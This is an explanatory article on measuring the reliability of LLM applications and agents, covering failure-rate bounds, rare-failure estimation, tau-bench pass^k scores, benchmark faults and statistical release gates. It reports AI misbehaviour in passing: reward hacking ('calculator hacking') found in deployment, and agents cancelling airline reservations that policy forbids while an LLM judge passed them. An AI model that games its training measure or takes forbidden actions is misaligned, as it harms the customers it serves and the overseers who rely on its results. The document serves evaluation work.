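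Testers have usually seen no failures and want to know how high the application's failure rate could still be. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Prompts | Chance of seeing a 0.01% failure at least once | 95% upper bound if no prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
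| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.010% |
| 92,100 | 99.99% | 0.0033% |

So a perfect score on 50 prompts, the upper end of IMDA's suggestion for a narrow topic, does not rule out a failure on one request in 18, or one in 68 for a perfect score on 200. Sets this small are suitable for finding common faults and checking known dangers, but they cannot show that a failure is rare enough for an application with thousands of users.

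A clean result also doesn't show that a problem exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when no failures are observed, the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower bound of zero on the failure rate. Measuring a rate takes more data than seeing one failure, because the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. To measure a 0.01% failure rate with a relative standard error of about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures and therefore about a million prompts.

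### What the bounds assume

Like the standard error of a pass rate, these bounds hold only for independent random draws from real requests. If someone had picked 200 of CheckMate's 5,800 submissions at random and found no errors, the upper bound of 1.5% would apply to the whole collection, which could still contain about 86 wrong verdicts. The same calculation can't be applied to a clean result on 200 prompts written by experts, because those prompts were not drawn from the service's traffic. An application may well fail more often on hard prompts than on ordinary ones, but this is not guaranteed.

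Ten generated variations on one scam, like repeated runs of one prompt, may provide little more evidence than a single case. Advai labelled each test with its input and repeat number, so an analyst can at least tell new inputs from repeats.

The bound also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If an LLM judge misses half of them, the true failure rate could still be nearly 12% after 50 prompts with no detected failures. The count of test prompts restarts at zero when the model or system prompt changes.

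### Estimating failures too rare to count

One way to work around the shortage of data is to record how close each query comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single attempt. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. If the queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. In practice, a few queries often account for most of the risk.

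The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, either by repeating it or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment. With 100,000 queries, that means the riskiest one in 100,000.

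Jones and colleagues forecast risks at 90,000 queries from only 900. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That helps in deciding whether a problem is likely to appear after release, but it is much too rough to certify a failure rate. The forecasts rely on a line fitted through ten points, which is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Repeating queries also takes a lot of computation. One experiment that did not rely on the model's word probabilities used 10,000 queries with at least 100 outputs for each.

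To get realistic test prompts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it again (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the team compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Over all 20 behaviours, however, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

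The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to train it. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that did not behave as they had in the original conversation. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the environmental differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This method still counts failures directly, so measuring a very rare one requires an enormous number of conversations.

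Other methods make failures artificially common and then correct for this. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that developers had trained further to write secure code. Typically, 2,000 attempts produced no failures before or after the extra training, so a direct test could not show whether it had helped. ALE compares the word probabilities of the two versions and shifts them in the opposite direction from the training. At one setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. ALE then uses the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes with this setting, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to estimate the real model's rate.

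That line is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong if the trend bends, but 37 of the 41 estimates checked against direct measurements were within a factor of three. With about 1,000 labelled attempts and a cheaper unlabelled scan, ALE could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful outputs. This method draws samples from a deliberately less safe model and weights each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the less safe one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

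All three need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which a business that rents a model through a developer interface often lacks. RARETRAP, the method Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and responses. It keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach a behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long responses. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and changing that model changes the estimates. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating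 how often users will see the behaviour.

For a service like CheckMate, replaying a random sample of past submissions may be the most practical way to start testing. It needs no access to the model's internals, and it uses messages that people really sent. But scam websites disappear, so the tester would need to save the linked pages along with the messages. Otherwise, an agent that opens a link six months later may find a blank page where the original victim saw a fake bank login.

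## Customer-service agents: measuring whether success repeats

The benchmark tau-bench tests customer-service agents on whole conversations. Every run of a task starts from the same simulated database, so testers can repeat the task many times and measure how often the agent succeeds. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched the benchmark in June 2024 with two domains, an airline and an online shop.

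The early results showed why one run per task is not enough. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run. The chance that it would complete the same task in all eight runs was only about 25%.

### One request, scored by the database

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a task from the airline domain. A customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, and the airline's policy does not allow it. A run has four steps:

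1. A language model plays the customer. Its instructions give it a goal and the details it needs to pursue that goal.
2. The agent receives the written policy and 12 tools. Six tools read the database, which holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six change it.
3. The agent should look up the reservation, see that the policy rules out a cancellation, and refuse.
4. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state, which here is the state it started in. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer a particular fact.

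In one run the agent cancelled the reservation anyway. The conversation ended politely, and an LLM judge that read the transcript passed the run, but the database check failed it.

Im ran 2,160 such conversations to see how often the judge and the database check disagree. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of the conversations. Human annotators confirmed forbidden changes in 11 conversations, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of these, even when given the policy. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

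A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one was made. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the rule relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a real airline has no answer key for its customers' requests.

The database check misses some failures too. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the airline database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. An agent might, for example, make the right change without first checking who the customer is. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) therefore recommends that testers write automatic checks on the agent's sequence of steps as well as on its result.

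### At least one success, or every success

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark score is the average of these values over all tasks. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works, and it also applies to an attacker who can keep trying. An airline needs pass^k because each run serves a different customer, so the airline can't keep only the best run.

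Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Say that n runs of a task produced c successes. Any k of those runs would all succeed with probability pᵏ. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k runs out of n, where C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. The share of choices with only successes is therefore an estimate of pᵏ that is correct on average:

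estimated pass^k = C(c,k)/C(n,k).

By the same reasoning, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), because a choice of k runs contains no success only when all k come from the n − c failures.

Raising the observed pass rate to the power k instead overestimates pass^k on average. With three successes in four runs, the estimate of pass^2 is C(3,2)/C(4,2) = 3/6, or 0.50, while 0.75² is 0.56. The formula requires at least k runs of each task. With exactly k runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

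Three agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8:

| Probability of success on each task | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 | above 0.999 |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | 0.90 | 0.58 | above 0.999 |
| 1 on nine tasks in ten, 0 on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^8. If the average is 0.9, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90. It is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

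Comparing the two figures also gives some idea of how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, so it could do some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Newer versions and scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. For instance, the agent may ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the customer does so on a simulated phone. In single runs, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. Its telecom score was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone itself, so guiding the customer accounted for part of the difficulty.

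Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecom domains, and AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, lists the benchmark as saturated. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a third version, released in March 2026, that adds voice calls and a banking domain. Text agents that reason before answering complete about 85% of the tasks used for the voice comparison, while voice agents complete 26% to 38% on calls with realistic noise and interruptions.

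In the banking domain, the agent must find its instructions among 698 documents. The average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks in a single run and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

Dividing pass^4 by the single-run score gives the chance that, after one success, three more runs of the same task would also succeed. That chance was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5, which could also do more of the tasks.

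*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether an AI can build a customer-service agent. It gives a coding agent a business's records, a simulated client to question, and a budget for running the finished service agent, which is then tried on simulated customers. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built service agents that passed 23.9% of these trials, compared with 82.2% for a reference that experts wrote. The coding agents tested their work before delivery, but they wrote the tests from their own understanding of the business, so the tests omitted any rule they had missed.

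### Ten runs of ten tasks

Running ten tasks ten times each gives 100 results, but they aren't 100 independent tests, as with the refund assistant's repeated complaints. Suppose an agent always passes seven of the tasks and always fails the other three. The formula for independent runs gives its 70% pass rate a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, but the actual standard error is about 15 points.

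Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for results that come in related groups. When every task has the same number of runs, the tester can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' pass rates by the square root of the number of tasks. In the example, the pass rates are seven ones and three zeros, so their standard deviation is 0.48 and the standard error is 0.48/√10, or 0.15.

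Real agents usually fall between this case and full independence. If a share ρ of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, then n runs of one task give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ten runs on each of ten tasks and ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. More runs per task show more precisely how dependable the agent is on those ten tasks, but the tester needs more tasks to learn how it would do on other requests.

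The usual error range is also unreliable for very small tests. Testers commonly report a range of two standard errors on either side of the score, which relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. In the example, that range runs from 39% to just over 100%, though no score can exceed 100%. If the agent had passed all ten tasks every time, the standard error would be zero, although its true rate on such tasks could still be as low as 74%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that such ranges are often far too narrow and recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests.

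Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across the four domains, and Sierra's banking percentages are consistent with 97 tasks run four times each. If so, GPT-5.2 passed all four runs on 9 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 20. The standard errors of these pass rates are about 3 and 4 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent, the 11-point gain could plausibly be anything from 1 to 21 points. GPT-5.5 is probably more dependable, but the claim that it is more than twice as dependable rests on a difference of 11 tasks.

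The figure after a plus-or-minus sign can also cover less uncertainty than readers expect. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 84.7 ± 2.3 on airline tasks. The 2.3 is the standard deviation over three runs of the same 50 tasks. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 50 tasks, which could be about 5 points.

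### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

Some tau-bench tasks ask for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35%.

Repeated runs would not have exposed this flaw, because the empty agent gets the same result every time and its pass^8 is also 38%. Running a deliberately useless agent exposes it immediately, and that agent's score shows how much of any other agent's score might require no skill. The telecom tasks in the 2025 version largely avoid the problem. Barres and colleagues built them by combining small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and used a program to confirm that each task stayed unsolved until every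 necessary step had been taken.

Other tasks had wrong answer keys. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The shop's policy requires customers to exchange an item for a different option, but the answer key required an exchange for the identical item. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent changes or cancels the reservation, but the key required $150 in compensation without either. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both tasks. The team found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks and released a corrected set.

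A badly specified task can also make a good agent look unreliable. Yano and colleagues found tasks in which the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which one to use. If the agent picks one of two cards at random, it passes half the time, so its pass^8 on that task is 0.4%. No improvement to the agent would raise it to 100%.

Sierra's March 2026 release included corrections from Amazon's audit and from outside contributors, several of them at Anthropic. The repository contained more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that used it. In October, Yano and colleagues still judged about 10% of the tasks in those two domains invalid. On the English version, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95% of runs on 41 airline tasks that they left alone, and 28% on six that they later repaired. On the repaired versions of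 those six, which were in Japanese, it passed 78%. The comparison is imperfect because the language also changed, but the model did worse in Japanese on the other 41 tasks, so the language is unlikely to explain the improvement.

They also found a serious fault in the scoring. When an agent returned an empty response or a badly formatted tool call, the software treated it as a technical breakdown, tried up to three more times, and then left the run out of the score. Yano and colleagues counted these runs as failures instead:

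| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Retail, original → corrected | Telecom, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 81.3 | 82.7 → 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 → 87.3 | 84.2 → 80.7 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 → 86.7 | 88.3 → 88.9 | 99.7 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 50.9 | 98.7 → 52.0 |

The original scoring put Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ahead of all three larger models on airline tasks. Half of its 150 airline runs ended with an empty response. The other models' scores changed by less than 4 points, some up and some down, so the fault matters most for weak models. Among the strongest models, a gap of two or three points in airline or retail is smaller than the share of invalid tasks, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them.

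Test tasks can also leak to the agents being tested. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline*, their public leaderboard, because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. To guard against models that had memorised the public tasks, Shi and colleagues changed every policy value in the airline and retail domains and updated the database and answers to match.

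### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

An agent can also fail because the model playing the customer makes a mistake, such as asking for something that contradicts its instructions. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. They separated critical errors, which make the task impossible, from harmless ones.

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
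|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Errors by the customer can lower pass^k substantially. If a critical error spoils 13% of airline runs at random, a perfect agent passes 87% of single runs, and its pass^8 is 0.87⁸, or 33%. If the errors always occur on the same 13% of tasks, its pass^8 is 87%. A low pass^8 may therefore be due as much to the customer's inconsistency as to the agent's.

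Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone. The customer model can check whether the phone is in airplane mode, so it is less likely to invent an answer. However, three critical errors in 50 conversations is a small count, and newer models may play the customer better than GPT-4.1 did.

Newer simulated customers still cause failures. In the Japanese retail tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs. An LLM judge attributed 23 of those failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer, and four to the benchmark. These attributions are as open to doubt as other LLM verdicts, but the simulated customer may have caused more than half of the failures that appear to be the agent's. Two testers who use different customer models, as Singapore and Korea did in a joint test, are to some extent running different tests.

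### Measuring reliability apart from capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate how dependable an agent is from how often it succeeds. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 measures for them:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
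- Robustness is how much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords a request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that remained after the audit. Each agent did every task five times. The team also gave it five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data it received.

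Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone only reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models' confidence ratings matched their success rates more closely, and rule violations became rarer. The most common violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

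Part of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark. The agents' confidence ratings looked noticeably more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because failing every time is consistent. This keeps the measure separate from success, but the agent with empty responses would get a perfect score, so a buyer needs to read consistency and accuracy together.

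The separation also breaks down at high success rates. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must be consistent on nearly every task, so its consistency score can't be lower than 0.98², or 0.96. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 50% it is zero. This lends some support to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. But agents are still far from that level in domains such as banking, where the best score on Sierra's leaderboard is below 40%.

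Five runs per task is also a small sample. A task that the agent passes exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. With 26 airline tasks, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is better supported than any ranking of the models, because it draws on many models and two benchmarks.

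Cuadron and colleagues looked for the steps where runs go wrong. They counted the extra and missing actions in each run, relative to a correct solution, and compared failed runs with successful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Some of this difference arises because the test grades the database, so an unwanted change is far more likely to cause a failure than an unnecessary search.

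Their remedy was to ask the customer for confirmation before any change, remind the agent of the relevant rules, and trim old material from the conversation. One model's success rate on airline tasks rose by 28% in relative terms. Im also placed checks before database changes, but found no significant reduction in forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of runs without the checks. The checks rejected legitimate requests because the summary they relied on had dropped the order's status and the record that the customer had proved her identity. Developers who add such checks should test them on legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones.

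## A release gate: deciding whether a new version is worse

Developers who add a safeguard to an agent, reword its prompt or switch it to a newer model need to know whether the change caused a regression, meaning that it broke something that used to work. A release gate automatically tests each new version for regressions and decides whether it may go ahead. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports every run of one such gate over four weeks.

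### Five measures and three decisions

The application was a marketing analytics assistant, used internally before its launch. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and divided the work among eight agents, with tasks such as screening questions, looking up information and writing replies. Whenever a developer merged new code, the gate sent the assistant a set of questions. Some were ordinary requests, some needed several tools or turns, and others were traps, such as questions about features that do not exist, or outright attacks. The gate then calculated five measures.

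| Measure | What it counts | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests with no recorded problem | At least 80% |
| Context | Follow-up research questions on which the assistant kept the thread | At least 90% |
| Latency | The time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety | Attacks and borderline requests handled properly | At least 95% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers that cite a source, out of those that need one | At least 80% |

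If all five measures pass, the gate promotes the version. If any measure falls below 70% of its target (56% for evidence coverage), the gate rolls the version back. Otherwise, the result is "hold", and the engineers review the version.

The 70% rule makes no sense for latency, where lower is better. Maiorano's pseudocode treats any value below the target as a failure, including a fast response time. Run as written, it would not have promoted any version, because every run came in under 15 seconds. The reported decisions follow the rules as described in the text, so the error is probably only in the pseudocode. A team can test its gate for such errors by running it on made-up results for which the right decision is obvious.

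### What the gate caught

The gate ran 38 times over about 20 releases. It rolled back the first two runs, in which only half of the answers that needed a source cited one, and promoted the other 36. It never used "hold". In informal tests before the study, 88% to 95% of such answers had cited a source, so the assistant had probably regressed, and conventional tests of the code would not have caught it.

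Maiorano also recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both bad runs, and Maiorano concludes that this measure is the main one for identifying severe regressions. The argument is close to circular, because the gate's verdict defined which runs were severe failures, and evidence coverage was the only measure those runs had failed. The two runs were also consecutive and may well have had the same fault.

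Two measures, context and safety, never responded to any change in the assistant. Context stayed at 100%, and the safety score changed only when the question bank changed. It was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 questions, 98% in every run with 88, and 96% in every run with 106. The safeguards may have been stable, but these results don't show that the gate would detect a weakened one. The team could test this by switching off the input filter.

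The task success rate gradually fell as the question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions, which is plausible, but a decline in the assistant would look the same. Including a fixed core of questions in every run would distinguish the two explanations.

To check the gate's results for single replies, Maiorano showed 60 of them to two people and an LLM judge. The gate had failed 20 of these, 16 of them for slowness, which nobody can see by reading a reply. More worryingly, the judge rejected nine of the 40 replies the gate had passed, for faults such as invented feature names and answers that broke off. The published agreement rates imply that one person rejected four of the 40 and the other six. If these rejection rates applied to every pass, the average task success would be between 76% and 88% instead of 97.9%, and the pass mark of 80% lies inside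 that range.

No promoted version led to a later rollback, but that only means later versions passed the same gate. There is no independent record of faults that users found, so the share of regressions the gate missed is unknown. Its performance on another company's application is also unknown.

The gate also compares each version with a fixed pass mark of 80%, not with the previous version. An assistant that usually succeeds 95% of the time could drop 14 points and still be released. In run 26 the assistant passed 103 of 106 tests, in run 27 it passed 97, and the gate promoted both. The six extra failures could be a regression or bad luck, and a fixed pass mark can't distinguish the two.

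### Checks that do not need one exact answer

A conventional test compares the output with a stored answer. That fails for the refund assistant, which can confirm a refund in many acceptable wordings. Developers can instead specify properties that every output must have, such as that the refund never exceeds the price of the item and that the amount in the message matches the payment record. These rules need no stored answer, so they also work on real customers' requests. However, they can miss a wrong decision, such as refusing to refund the leaking kettle, which breaks neither rule.

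Dobslaw and colleagues call a check of this kind, which evaluates a single run, an atomic oracle. An aggregated oracle combines the verdicts on several runs, either by a strict or majority rule or by reporting how much the results vary. It can also combine an LLM judge's repeated verdicts on the same reply. The extended 2026 version of their study covers six testing tools, and still none has a rule for combining repeated runs of one input.

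A sensitivity study by Dobslaw and colleagues shows how much one run can mislead. DroidAgent, an agent that operates Android apps, was asked to create a flashcard deck named "Computer Science". It succeeded in one run out of ten with GPT-3.5 and in nine out of ten with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 mostly got stuck on a permission pop-up. Its one success took 20 actions, 13 of which achieved nothing, while GPT-4o's successes took seven or eight. Their sample test for this task requires fewer than 20 actions, so GPT-3.5 would have failed it every time. A tester who ran GPT-4o once would have had a one-in-ten chance of seeing its only failure. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 90% one, at least on this task.

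Metamorphic relations, which link a known change in the input to an expected effect on the output, need no stored answer either. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. It defines a metamorphic relation as a property any correct system must satisfy, so a violation points to a fault.

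For the refund assistant, the tester can start from the complaint about the $40 kettle that arrived 20 days ago, and change the message, the shop's test records, or both:

| Change | Expected effect | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the complaint | Same decision | Sensitivity to wording |
| Move delivery back to 45 days ago | Approval becomes refusal | Last year's 60-day policy |
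| Raise the kettle's price to $80 | The refund doubles | A wrong or remembered amount |
| Add a toaster to the same order | Same refund | Refunding the whole order |

Relations that require the output to change are useful. An assistant that refuses everyone passes the rewording test but fails when the tester changes the delivery date.

Nondeterminism complicates the rewording test. Suppose the shop sends each complaint twice, word for word, and gets conflicting decisions 4% of the time. A 2% error rate is enough to cause this, because two independent attempts then conflict with probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4%. The shop then pairs each complaint with a paraphrase and gets conflicts 9% of the time. Of those 9 percentage points, 4 would have appeared without any rewording, so only the remaining 5 are evidence that wording affects decisions.

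With 200 pairs of each kind, the standard error of the excess is about 2.5 points, so the true excess could be anywhere from almost zero to 10 points. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the range narrows to between 3 and 7 points.

### How many cases it takes to see a small fall

The same arithmetic applies to comparing versions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a standard formula for the number of independent cases each version needs:

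n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ is the lower rate that the test should be able to detect. α is the risk of a false alarm, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of false alarm and 80% power, the z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

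For a fall from 90% to 85%, the square bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175. Dividing by 0.05² gives 87, and multiplying by 6.18 gives 538, so each version needs about 540 cases. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes only 155 cases per version, but detecting a fall to 89% takes about 11,600.

With 133 questions, the size of the largest bank in the marketing study, such a test would detect the fall from 90% to 85% about a third of the time. The actual gate would do worse, promoting the weaker version about 19 times in 20, because 85% is above its pass mark.

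Whether 540 cases are practical depends on the application. The marketing gate took about 6 seconds for each additional test, so 540 would take just under an hour. That is reasonable overnight but slow for every merge. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so testing both versions would cost $5,400 to $16,200.

Bhardwaj also proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail. Suppose the pass mark is 85%. An agent that passes 45 of 50 runs has a 95% interval from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes. "Inconclusive" differs from the marketing gate's "hold", which depends on a low score and not on too little evidence.

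A team still has to decide what to do with inconclusive versions. If it releases them all, it may lose a point at a time without any single comparison detecting a regression. Comparing each version with one from a few months ago, as well as with the last one, would help reveal a slow decline. A team can also block too many releases, for example by running a separate 5% test on each of 50 scenarios and blocking the release if any test finds a regression. Even with no real regression, 50 independent tests would block 92% of releases. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

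### Pairing cases and stopping early

The figure of 540 assumes that each version is tested on its own independent cases. Teams usually run both versions on the same cases, so they can compare the results case by case. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) looks only at the cases whose result changed between versions. If the new version is no worse, a changed case should be as likely to have improved as to have worsened, like the toss of a fair coin. This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, from 1947.

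Runs 26 and 27 of the marketing gate are an example, assuming they used the same 106 questions. Suppose a changed result is equally likely to be better or worse. If six questions went from pass to fail and none improved, the chance of all six changes being for the worse is 1/2⁶, or 1.6%. But run 26 had three failures, so up to three questions could have improved. If all three did, nine got worse, and the chance of nine or more of the 12 changes being for the worse is 7.3%. The two success rates alone aren't enough to tell which happened, so a gate should save the result of every case. Run 27 also had the lowest task success of all 38 runs, and we should expect the worst of 38 runs to look unusual.

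Pairing can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If a new version breaks 7% of cases and repairs 2%, the success rate falls by 5 points and 9% of cases change. The test then needs roughly 6.18 × 0.09/0.05², or about 220 cases. Pairing doesn't help if both versions fail at random. With success rates of 90% and 85%, 22% of cases would then change by chance, and the same formula gives about 540, as many as without pairing. Pairing helps when some cases are reliably easy and others reliably hard, as is common.

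Kübler and colleagues tested models rather than applications. They compressed part of a small Llama model's working memory, and its accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. By their test, a result this lopsided had about a 1 in 59,000 chance of occurring without a real decline. They also recommend dropping cases that are unlikely to change, because these add work but no information. That is good advice for a compressed model, but riskier for an application. A new prompt or a bug in the code can break a case that has passed for months, and a team that had dropped the case would not see the failure.

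Another way to save is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score. Suppose the refund assistant's success rate is known to be 90%, and the shop wants to catch a fall to 85% with the same error risks as before:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each failure adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, because failures are more likely at 85%. Each success subtracts ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057.
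3. If the score reaches 2.77, the tester stops and blocks the version. If it drops to −1.56, the tester stops and passes it.

Seven failures at the very start would end the test, and so would 28 successes. On average, the test takes about 125 cases if the version is fine and about 155 if it has fallen to 85%. A test of fixed size against a known rate needs about 250. (That is fewer than 540 because only one version has to be measured.)

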